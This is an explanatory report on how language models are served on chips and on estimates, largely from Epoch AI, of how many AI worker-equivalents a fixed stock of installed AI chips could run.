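# Inference efficiency and the number of AI workers a fixed chip stock can run

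## How language models are served, and what a fixed chip stock means

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on specialised chips in data centres. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If that growth stopped, how much more AI labour could the chips already installed supply?

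A fixed stock of chips can certainly run some more AI workers over time, because a chip's output depends on which model it runs and how engineers run it, and both can improve while the chip stays the same. Inference efficiency is the useful output of a given quality that an operator gets from a unit of chip time. Understanding where the improvements come from, and why some of them run out, requires a rough picture of what a chip does when a model answers a request.

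A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, and inference, which is running the finished model for users, doesn't change them. To produce a token, the chip combines the text so far with the weights, doing one multiplication and one addition for each weight it uses. A model that uses 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, plus some more for processing earlier text. Many recent models leave most of their weights unused for any given token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses one of these, the open Chinese model Kimi K2.6, as its test case. Kimi K2.6 stores about 1 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them, called its active parameters, for each token.

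### Prefill, decode and the context cache

Serving a request has two stages. In prefill, the chip passes the whole input through the model at once. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to run the model again for every token.

The model also has to take account of all the earlier text when it generates each new token. Reprocessing that text every time would be far too slow, so the chip stores intermediate values for each token it has already processed. This store is the context cache (engineers call it the KV cache, for the "keys" and "values" it holds). *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates its size for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Each of the model's 80 layers keeps 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers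 of 2 bytes each, so one token takes 327,680 bytes. A conversation or document of 128,000 tokens fills about 42 gigabytes, on top of the 140 gigabytes that the weights occupy. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power, has 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Two speed limits

A chip moves data from its memory to the units that do arithmetic. The transfer and the arithmetic can happen at the same time, so the slower one determines how long the work takes. The work is called compute-bound if the arithmetic is slower and memory-bound if the transfer is.

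The H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, but it can fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. Singh divides the first figure by the second to show that the chip must do about 295 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. In decode for a single user, each weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, or one operation per byte, so the chip uses about 1/295 of its arithmetic capacity. Better software for running the calculation can do little to change this. In prefill, the chip uses each fetched weight a thousand times for an input of a thousand tokens, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review of available chips, conclude that memory is the decisive constraint on running these models, especially in decode.

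### Why many users are cheaper than one

Chips can use the arithmetic capacity that sits idle during decode by serving many users together. The chip fetches the weights once and uses them to produce one new token for every request in the group, called a batch. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to making one trip to the warehouse for many customers.

*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, shows the size of the effect with an example. A version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and a context cache one fifth of its original size runs on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips. The weights take up 26 gigabytes. Each user's cache holds 8,192 tokens of context and takes up 1.34 gigabytes. At every step the chips must read the weights and every user's cache once, and together they can read about 6.5 trillion bytes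 a second.

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 GB | 4.2 ms | 240 | 240 |
| 8 | 37 GB | 5.6 ms | 1,429 | 179 |
| 64 | 112 GB | 17.0 ms | 3,757 | 59 |
| 240 | 348 GB | 53.0 ms | 4,529 | 19 |

With 64 users, the same eight chips produce almost sixteen times as many tokens as with one. The chips cost the same to run for an hour either way, so a token costs about a sixteenth as much. These are ceilings that assume perfect efficiency, which real systems don't reach. Going from 64 users to 240, in the last row, adds only a fifth to the output, because the chips then spend most of their time reading caches, and each user has a separate cache. The 240-user batch is also hypothetical, since it would need 348 gigabytes of memory and the eight chips have 128 between them.

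For bigger models the saving can be far larger. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, puts the penalty for not batching at up to a thousandfold. Epoch AI's formulas for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips also show a large saving. For requests with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the memory work for a batch of B users takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds. If the two overlap perfectly, output rises with each added user until B reaches about 870, when the arithmetic takes as long as the memory work. A batch of that size yields nearly 600 times the output of a single user. This ratio somewhat overstates the benefit of batching, because the formula assumes that the chips read all trillion weights even for one user, who would need only a fraction of them.

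Batching makes each user wait longer, as the last column of the table shows. AI companies charge more for faster responses. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, mentions "fast modes" that deliver tokens 2.5 times as quickly for six times the price. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds a similar trade-off between speed and cost with a fuller model of serving, which also counts the time chips spend exchanging data and the fixed delays in every step.

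The rate at which a chip produces tokens depends on the model, how much context each request carries and how long the user will wait. Software agents that work overnight can tolerate slow responses, which allows each chip to produce more tokens in total, but they also tend to carry very long contexts, which reduces that output.

### From tokens to workers

Tokens are a poor measure of labour by themselves. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts them by dividing the tokens that a company's models process in a day by the tokens it takes to match one human working day. If one splits the first of those numbers into its parts, the result is an accounting identity:

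**workers = chips × tokens per chip per day × share of chips used for inference ÷ tokens per worker-day**

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a company has 1,000 chips that can each produce 10 million tokens a day. It uses half of them to serve users and the other half to train new models. If an AI system uses 1 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day, the company can run 5,000 AI workers. Doubling the tokens each chip produces or halving the tokens needed for a day's work would raise that number to 10,000.

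A "worker" here means a worker-equivalent, which is the amount of AI output that matches one human working day on tasks the AI can already do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 7 million worker-equivalents in 2025, with an enormous margin of error. It warns that this doesn't mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people, because those jobs include much that no current model can do.

Most techniques for making models more efficient to run raise the second term, tokens per chip per day, by easing one or both of the speed limits. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so the chip has fewer bytes to fetch, and it also speeds up the calculation on chips with fast low-precision arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model, such as Kimi K2.6, uses only part of its weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, though all the weights must still sit in memory. Speculative decoding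 has a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them in one pass. This uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so it helps only while decode is memory-bound. A smaller context cache gives the chip less to read and leaves room in memory for more users. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and where the small model is good enough for the job, each token takes less computation.

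The fourth term, tokens per worker-day, can undo these gains. A model that reasons longer before answering uses more tokens for the same day's work. A compressed model can also use more tokens if it needs more attempts to reach the right answer, an effect known as token inflation. If a technique doubles both tokens per chip and tokens per worker-day, the number of workers stays the same.

The third term, the share of chips used for inference, cannot exceed one. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference. If OpenAI had used all of it for inference, it could have run about 2.3 times as many workers, with no further gain possible from this term.

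### What "fixed" assumes

A fixed chip stock means that the first term stops growing, because no chips are added or replaced with better ones. Nobody expects exactly this, but there are reasons to think growth will slow. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of gross world product, and it already consumes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the buildout. The largest AI developers have lately grown faster than the industry by taking a rising share of the world's chips. Once they can't increase that share further, keeping up fourfold growth a year would require them and their suppliers to more than double spending annually. High-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips, is also scarce, and Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency's expectation that it will remain so until at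 least the end of 2027.

None of this stops the stock from growing. Even flat spending would keep adding chips for years, as Epoch AI points out, and the new chips would be better than the old ones. The fixed stock is a limiting case, useful because it separates the effect of efficiency from the effect of buying more hardware, which are hard to tell apart in the record of recent years.

The assumption leaves out wear. Chips fail, and without replacements the first term would shrink, though how fast is disputed. A widely repeated claim gives AI chips three years at most under heavy use, but Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces it to a pseudonymous investor's post that quotes an unnamed Google engineer. He finds better evidence from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of its best-cooled chips still worked after three years. After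 six years, survival ranged from above 90% in the coolest positions to a little over 60% in the warmest. Today's chips draw more power and do different work, so Titan is only a rough guide. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales assume a typical life of three to six years. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which analyses two and a half years of errors on one large system, projects that bigger installations would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures.

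Operators retire many chips before they break. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that where electricity is the scarce resource, a newer chip that does more work per watt can make running an older one a waste of power. That pressure disappears if no better chips arrive, so a frozen stock would probably stay in service longer than chips do now. The stock is also young. If computing power tripled in 2025, about two thirds of what existed at the end of that year was less than a year old. Ignoring wear seems reasonable over two or three years but would be badly wrong over ten.

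The other omission has the opposite effect, because chips in a fixed stock can be moved from one use to another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 went to research and training, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, had chips it could have moved to inference. Beyond the AI developers, chips that pick advertisements and rank posts could also be moved. Two things limit such moves. Some of the chips that run a developer's models belong to cloud partners, and the developer may have no say in how else they are used. And a company that stopped all research and training would lose the new models that bring many efficiency gains, including distilled and mixture-of-experts models.

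### Copies without new capabilities

Interest in counting AI workers comes largely from an argument about economic growth that Epoch AI sets out. Labour limits how fast an economy can expand, and the human population cannot double in a year, but the number of AI chips can. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, the workforce could grow many times faster than today, and the economy with it. The result would be a transformative impact, meaning a change in economic growth or in the pace of research comparable to the industrial revolution.

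That argument relies on the number of chips doubling, which a fixed chip stock rules out. Efficiency could make up for this, since doubling the tokens per chip has the same effect in the identity as doubling the number of chips. The argument's other premise, full substitution, is a separate matter. Present-capability AI, meaning systems no more capable than today's however many copies run, can do only some tasks. The share of tasks it can do in a job, a field or a whole economy is its task coverage. No term in the identity measures task coverage, and running more copies of a model doesn't enable it to do tasks it can't already do.

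## How many tokens existing chips can produce

Any estimate of how many tokens the world's chips can produce must assume a model for them to run. In its May 2026 supply model, Epoch AI assumed that every GB200 and GB300 chip Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Epoch AI assumes that they all sit in racks of 72, wired together to work as one machine. A GB200 rack can do 720 quadrillion operations a second at 4-bit precision and read 576 trillion bytes a second from memory.

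On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Kimi K2.6 scores close to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 8 points below GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The totals below therefore describe tokens of about the quality that the best models reached in mid-2025. Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, in which case the same racks would produce fewer tokens with it.

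### How long a batch takes

Epoch AI's standard request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, slightly more than the average on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. For each stage of serving, Epoch AI calculates the time for arithmetic and the time for memory transfers, and uses the longer of the two. Let B be the number of users in the batch.

In prefill, each input token needs two operations per active weight, or 64 billion operations in total. An 8,000-token input needs 512 trillion operations, which the rack completes in 0.71 milliseconds. Attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the earlier ones, adds some time, and Epoch AI rounds the total to 1 millisecond per user. The arithmetic for a batch of B users therefore takes B milliseconds.

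Prefill is compute-bound for any batch of realistic size because the arithmetic takes far longer than the memory transfers. The trillion weights occupy half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes in total, and the rack reads them in 0.87 milliseconds. Writing a 280-megabyte context cache takes another 0.0005 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic takes about as long as these transfers with one user in the batch, but with 100 users it takes 100 milliseconds, while the transfers still take less than one.

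Decode, by contrast, is memory-bound. The rack has to read the weights again for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes a total of 868 milliseconds. It also reads each user's cache at every step, which adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user over the 1,000 steps. Memory time for a batch of B users is therefore 868 + 0.5B milliseconds. The arithmetic on the weights takes only 0.09 milliseconds per user, an eighth of the prefill figure, because there are an eighth as many tokens. Attention takes longer than that. Epoch AI gives the total decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place and 0.5 in another. Even with the higher figure, memory takes longer than arithmetic at every batch size.

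The two stages suit each other. While the rack waits for memory during decode, its idle arithmetic units can start on the inputs of the next batch, a technique that engineers call chunked prefill. If the overlap is perfect, adding up the two stages gives:

**cycle time = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds**

The table works this out for five batch sizes.

| Users in the batch | Arithmetic | Memory transfers | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
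|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 ms | 870 ms | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 | 333 |

Beyond about 870 users, the rack's output stops rising, and a larger batch only slows the output each user receives. This figure uses the higher estimate of decode arithmetic, 0.5 milliseconds. At 0.3 milliseconds, the crossover moves to about 1,090 users and the ceiling rises from 667,000 to 769,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI's formula gives close to 0.3 milliseconds with Kimi's dimensions, so the published ceiling may be a little low. Memory capacity isn't the limit at this input length, since the weights and the caches of 869 users together take up about 740 of the rack's 13,400 gigabytes.

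Epoch AI also assumes that operators use speculative decoding, which eases the memory limit so that a rack can approach its ceiling with a smaller batch. Epoch AI gives the resulting output as 610,000 tokens a second in one passage and 640,000 in another, both a little under the 667,000 in the table.

### What real racks achieve

These formulas assume hardware that never loses time. To measure how far real systems fall short, Epoch AI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes it as an independent, reproducible measurement of serving speed across many chips and software systems. Epoch AI took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's core architecture, and fitted corrections to bring its predictions as close as possible to the measured times. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed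 and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds for every token. The memory figure is so low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to each other, which the formulas leave out.

These corrections lower a GB200 rack's output from 610,000 to about 400,000 tokens a second. The arithmetic correction explains almost all of the drop, since 65% of 610,000 is 397,000. Poor memory performance matters much less for short requests, because an operator can make up for it by enlarging the batch. A larger batch also spreads the fixed delay over more users, so the best batch in practice is larger than 870.

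The delay sharply limits each user's speed. At 5 milliseconds a token, no user could receive more than 200 tokens a second without speculative decoding, whereas the speeds in the idealised table are several times higher.

The figure of 400,000 is an extrapolation, because the fastest Kimi runs in InferenceX used systems substantially smaller than a full rack. The uncorrected formulas overestimated the measured output fivefold on average, though by less in the high-output runs that resemble efficient serving. Measurements elsewhere also show that batching helps less than it would on ideal hardware. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues on Nvidia's older A800 chips, in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 made serving 2.6 times cheaper. It would have become six times cheaper if the extra requests had added no work.

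By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough GB200 chips for 27,000 racks. At 400,000 tokens a second per rack, they produce 10.8 billion tokens a second. The 21,000 GB300 racks each have 50% more arithmetic capacity, and if their output rises in proportion, they produce another 12.6 billion. Epoch AI rounds the total to 20 billion. It repeats the calculation for two longer inputs, which represent coding agents and other software that processes large amounts of text.

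| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The last column shows Epoch AI's totals multiplied by the number of tokens in each request. From the first row to the last, output falls fortyfold, but the number of tokens the racks process falls only about threefold. Most of the drop in output occurs because the racks have to process 128 input tokens for each output token. The rest comes mainly from attention, which needs more computation per token as the text gets longer, so its total computation in prefill grows with the square of the length. The crossover batch also shrinks, from about 870 users to 130 for inputs of 25,000 tokens.

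The total for long inputs is probably too low for agents as they work today. Epoch AI assumes each request is new, so the rack must process all 128,000 tokens before it writes anything. A coding agent instead sends dozens of requests in the same conversation, each adding a little text, and the operator can keep the cache between them. SemiAnalysis, which added such sessions to its benchmark in August 2026, describes real traffic as long conversations that heavily reuse earlier prefill work. If 48,000 racks produce 500 million tokens a second, each rack produces about 10,400, so a request with 1,000 output tokens occupies a rack for nearly 100 milliseconds. If the cache already exists, the rack spends most of its time reading the cache's 4.5 gigabytes a thousand times, which takes about 26 milliseconds at the corrected memory speed. By this rough calculation, the same racks could then produce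 a few times as many tokens.

All these totals count only the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025. Dividing 20 billion by 0.4 gives 50 billion tokens a second for all AI chips, which is too high because many of the other chips are older and serve large models less well.

### A few fast workers or many slow ones

An operator can also deliver each user's tokens faster by accepting less total output from a rack. Ege Erdil's 2025 model for Epoch AI calculates the reduction in output. The model adds the time that chips spend exchanging data to either memory time or arithmetic time, whichever is longer.

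Splitting a model across more chips leaves each chip fewer weights to read, so the next token comes sooner. But the chips must combine their partial results about four times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes some minimum time however little data it carries. As an operator adds chips, reading time shrinks and exchange time grows, until adding another chip slows the model down. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with 8-bit weights and speculative decoding, Erdil puts the turning point at 24 H100s and 189 tokens a second. These delays limit speed however much an operator spends. Without them, according to Epoch AI's summary of the work, operators could quadruple the speed for every doubling of cost.

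Running a model close to its maximum speed is very wasteful. Erdil's figures for DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese mixture-of-experts model, assume H100s that rent for $2 an hour. The fastest arrangement uses 14 chips to serve a single user at 215 tokens a second. A more economical one uses 54 chips to serve 247 users at 116 tokens a second each, for $1.10 per million tokens. Each chip produces about 15 tokens a second in the first arrangement and 530 in the second. The 14 chips could therefore run one copy of the model at 215 tokens a second or, as their share of the larger group, 64 copies at a little over half that speed. The first arrangement is an extreme case, and those between the two waste less.

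For work that divides into independent pieces, such as checking thousands of documents, the 64 slower copies get through far more. Extra copies can't shorten a single long chain of reasoning, because each step needs the result of the one before. A count of AI workers on a fixed chip stock therefore needs to include how fast each one runs. A GB200 rack producing 400,000 tokens a second could run about 11,400 simultaneous streams at 35 tokens a second each, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users will tolerate. At 100 tokens a second each, it could run at most 4,000, and probably fewer, since higher speeds require smaller batches.

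Commercial providers have tended to favour speed. To reproduce the prices and speeds on the market in 2024, Erdil had to assume that customers value a token roughly in proportion to the cube of the speed at which it arrives, so that doubling the speed makes a token worth eight times as much. People waiting at a screen may well value speed that much, but an operator trying to get as much labour as possible out of a fixed stock of chips could run background work more slowly and produce more tokens. Once the batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, slowing down further does not increase output.

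A freeze would also rule out using faster memory to speed up individual workers. In Erdil's model, speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so bandwidth has to increase eightfold to double speed. Smaller AI models could still make workers faster on the same chips. Speed falls with the square root of an AI model's size if all its weights are active, so a model a quarter as large runs about twice as fast.

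### The size of the stock and what a freeze would remove

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The worldwide count covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

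By the end of 2025 these companies had sold chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents, but not all of them were running because data centres need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Installing the rest would increase the working stock by between a quarter and two thirds, even without further sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five US developers with the most computing power. OpenAI has the most, with an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million). The central estimates for all five add up to 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51% of the chips in operation.

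Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the stock's total computing power rose 2.6-fold in the year ending in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 12 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025 therefore implies about 31 million by mid-2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter.

Peak arithmetic is a poor guide to how many tokens a chip can serve, especially when memory limits decoding. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The news site iXBT describes the index in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), whose title translates as "total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year". By this measure, a GB300 can handle as many requests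 as eight of Nvidia's older H200s, a far larger advantage than its peak arithmetic suggests. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity to serve agents. Other chips therefore supply a little over a third as much agent capacity as Blackwell for the same peak arithmetic, so scaling up the Blackwell totals in proportion to peak computing power would overstate the world's output. The index estimates potential output, and in a test with Kimi K3, a newer model, GB300s reached about half of the predicted level.

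How fast this capacity grows depends on the kind of work. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It concluded that the number of tokens the chips could serve, for a fixed model and input length, was growing 3.4-fold a year, and judged that demand was growing faster. By the newer index, capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 came from the new chips' better memory, faster connections and lower-precision arithmetic.

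Several signs suggest that growth in agent capacity will slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the whole stock. Moving from the H200 to the GB300 raised agent capacity per chip eightfold, but Epoch AI expects the next step, to Nvidia's VR200, to raise it only about 2.2-fold. Epoch AI estimates that total computing power has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The amount added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace continues, growth of the total will also settle at about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown but warns that it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

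At 3.4-fold a year, new hardware would multiply the world's token supply by nearly 12 in two years, or by about 6 at 2.5-fold a year. A freeze would remove all of that growth, and software and model efficiency would have to improve just as fast to replace it.

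## Converting tokens into AI workers

The number of workers a supply of tokens represents depends on how many tokens an estimate counts as a working day. Published values range from 240,000 to 8 million, so this choice alone can change the result more than thirtyfold. Other estimates compare chips with human brains or start from the computing power used to train a model.

### Thinking speed and completed tasks

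Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for OpenAI starts with the number of tokens GPT-5 handled each day, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, which could do roughly 10²⁵ useful operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, depending on its size, which OpenAI hasn't published. Dividing capacity by operations per token gives 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by an assumed 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for business customers, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 19 trillion.

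The simplest way to convert these tokens into workers is to treat human thought as a stream of words. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks roughly 182,000 words in eight hours, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token achieves as much as a token of human thought, which there is little reason to expect. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thinking. In programming, GPT-5 uses more tokens than a person. A software task that takes a person an hour, or 30,000 tokens of thought, typically takes GPT-5 between 100,000 and 1 million tokens.

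That last figure is the basis of a second method, which counts the tokens AI systems use on tasks that take people a known amount of time. The tasks come from METR, an organisation that times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. At GPT-5's rate, eight hours of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would supply 2.4 to 24 million AI workers.

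Epoch AI combined both methods to produce a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is near the middle of the task-based range on a logarithmic scale, and far below 80 million. It is right to give the task data more weight because they measure what the tokens accomplished.

These estimates multiply an hour's tokens by eight, which gives the total for eight separate one-hour tasks. Those can be much easier for an AI system than one task that takes a day. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take people 2 hours and 42 minutes, and an 80% chance on tasks that take about half an hour. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. A model that spent 5 million tokens on a task of 2 hours and 42 minutes would use about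 15 million per working day, nearly twice the top of Epoch AI's range. METR also warns that comparing token counts between models can be misleading, because the software around each model affects how many it uses.

In a more recent estimate, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divides 10 trillion tokens a day at OpenAI by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day to get 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. This provides little independent support for Epoch AI's estimate, since it explicitly follows the same method. The 500,000 figure is the average number of tokens that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. A model may need more or fewer tokens than this to match eight hours of a researcher's work. The estimate also concerns a future system, and assumes that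 AI with the skills of an expert researcher will cost about as much to run as today's models.

### Brains and training runs

An older method, which doesn't use tokens, assumes that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that AI needs as many to do the same work. OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, would be enough for 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the published numbers, 7 million and 100,000, differ by a factor of only 70, or 60 without the rounding.

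Even a factor of 60 overstates the disagreement, because the 116,000 brains run day and night, whereas the token methods count eight-hour workdays. Counted the same way, the brains would do the work of about 350,000 people, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

The rest of the gap exists because GPT-5 seems to need little computation for the tasks it can do. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 uses between 8 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁸ operations to do a day's software work. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform 2.9 × 10¹⁹ in eight hours, about six times the higher figure. The brain's rate is a guess. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who arrived at the same rate in 2020, claimed only that it was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software.

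A fourth method estimates how many copies of a new model its developer could run on the chips that trained it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this for GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. At 10¹² operations per token, the same chips could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies writing 10 tokens a second each. Holden Karnofsky used similar reasoning in 2022 to argue that whoever built the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in 2024 that there might be 100 million human-equivalents.

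These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed compute per token and speed of human thought. Davidson expected each token to take more compute as models grow, while Aschenbrenner expected efficiency gains to hold compute per token steady. Aschenbrenner also put human thought at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of the rate in Davidson's calculation. At Aschenbrenner's rate, the chips that trained GPT-4 could have run 1.8 million human-equivalents. The method also assumes that chips do as much arithmetic when serving a model as when training it, which memory limits often prevent. The method is most useful for a future model whose developer's chip stock is unknown, since chips that are already installed are better counted directly.

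### Why a copy is not a worker

How much work a given number of AI copies can do depends on how fast each one runs. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Dean's detailed projection for the last quarter of 2027 is lower, at 600,000 copies each producing 430 tokens a second.

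The headline figure is about 670 million tokens a second and the detailed one 260 million. At human thinking speed, these would be 240 million and 93 million worker-equivalents. At the token use Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, they would be 7 to 72 million and 3 to 28 million. In both conversions, a superintelligent system's tokens count for no more than GPT-5's, which is unfavourable to the scenario. But no chips installed today could produce those tokens in the way Dean describes. The projection relies on 10,000 specialised chips of a type nobody had built, each with the arithmetic capacity of 100 H100s, and on AI researchers shrinking the model to a fifth of its size within the year.

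Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts the roles that AI systems fill, because he wants to know how many systems might seem to deserve moral consideration. If one model on one group of chips holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, he counts a hundred digital minds. He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, but this total would include virtual friends that talk for only ten minutes a day and add hardly anything to the supply of labour.

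### Input and output tokens

A worker count will be wrong if only one of the two token figures being divided includes input tokens. Chan and colleagues' 500,000 tokens are output tokens. Epoch AI appears to treat the tokens GPT-5 uses on an hour-long task as output too, because it prices them at $10 per million, the rate for output.

The 19 trillion tokens a day at OpenAI probably include input. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so a total estimated from computing power covers both. Epoch AI also checks its total against Google's 35 trillion tokens a day, and it concluded in a later analysis of token supply that Google's counts very likely include both. If one token in nine were output, as in Epoch AI's standard request, OpenAI would have produced about 2 trillion output tokens a day. The task method would then give 260,000 to 2.6 million workers instead of 2.4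 million to 24 million. The correction may be smaller, because reasoning models write many tokens that users never see.

Agents read far more tokens than they write. On the benchmark of long computer tasks in *RecreationWorld* (2026), the average attempt took 191 to 741 turns and 23 to 259 million input tokens, depending on the model and the computer platform. The token totals count the earlier conversation again at every turn. The benchmark's cost estimates assume that 90% of the input comes from the cache, which would leave 2 to 26 million new tokens per attempt.

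*EpiBench* (2026) tests AI agents on research tasks that took human experts 39 hours in total, or about five working days. One model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, used 57 million tokens, nearly 12 million per human working day, and still had a relatively low success rate. Models generally processed tens of millions of input tokens over the whole benchmark and generated millions, so their output was very roughly a million tokens per human working day. That fits Epoch AI's range of 0.8 to 8 million if the range refers to output.

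### A baseline for the installed chips

Epoch AI's supply model for GB200 and GB300 racks counts output tokens separately from input, so its totals can be divided by output tokens per worker-day. With 25,000 tokens of input per request, the racks produce 6 billion output tokens a second, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ a day. That is enough for 65 million worker-equivalents at 8 million tokens per worker-day, or 650 million at 0.8 million.

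| Output tokens per worker-day | 8,000 input tokens per request | 25,000 input tokens | 128,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (human thinking speed) | 7.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 180 million |
| 500,000 (Chan and colleagues) | 3.5 billion | 1.0 billion | 86 million |
| 800,000 (Epoch AI, low) | 2.2 billion | 650 million | 54 million |
| 8 million (Epoch AI, high) | 220 million | 65 million | 5.4 million |

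In this calculation, the racks run Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI's task figures come from GPT-5. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 but may need more or fewer tokens for the same task.

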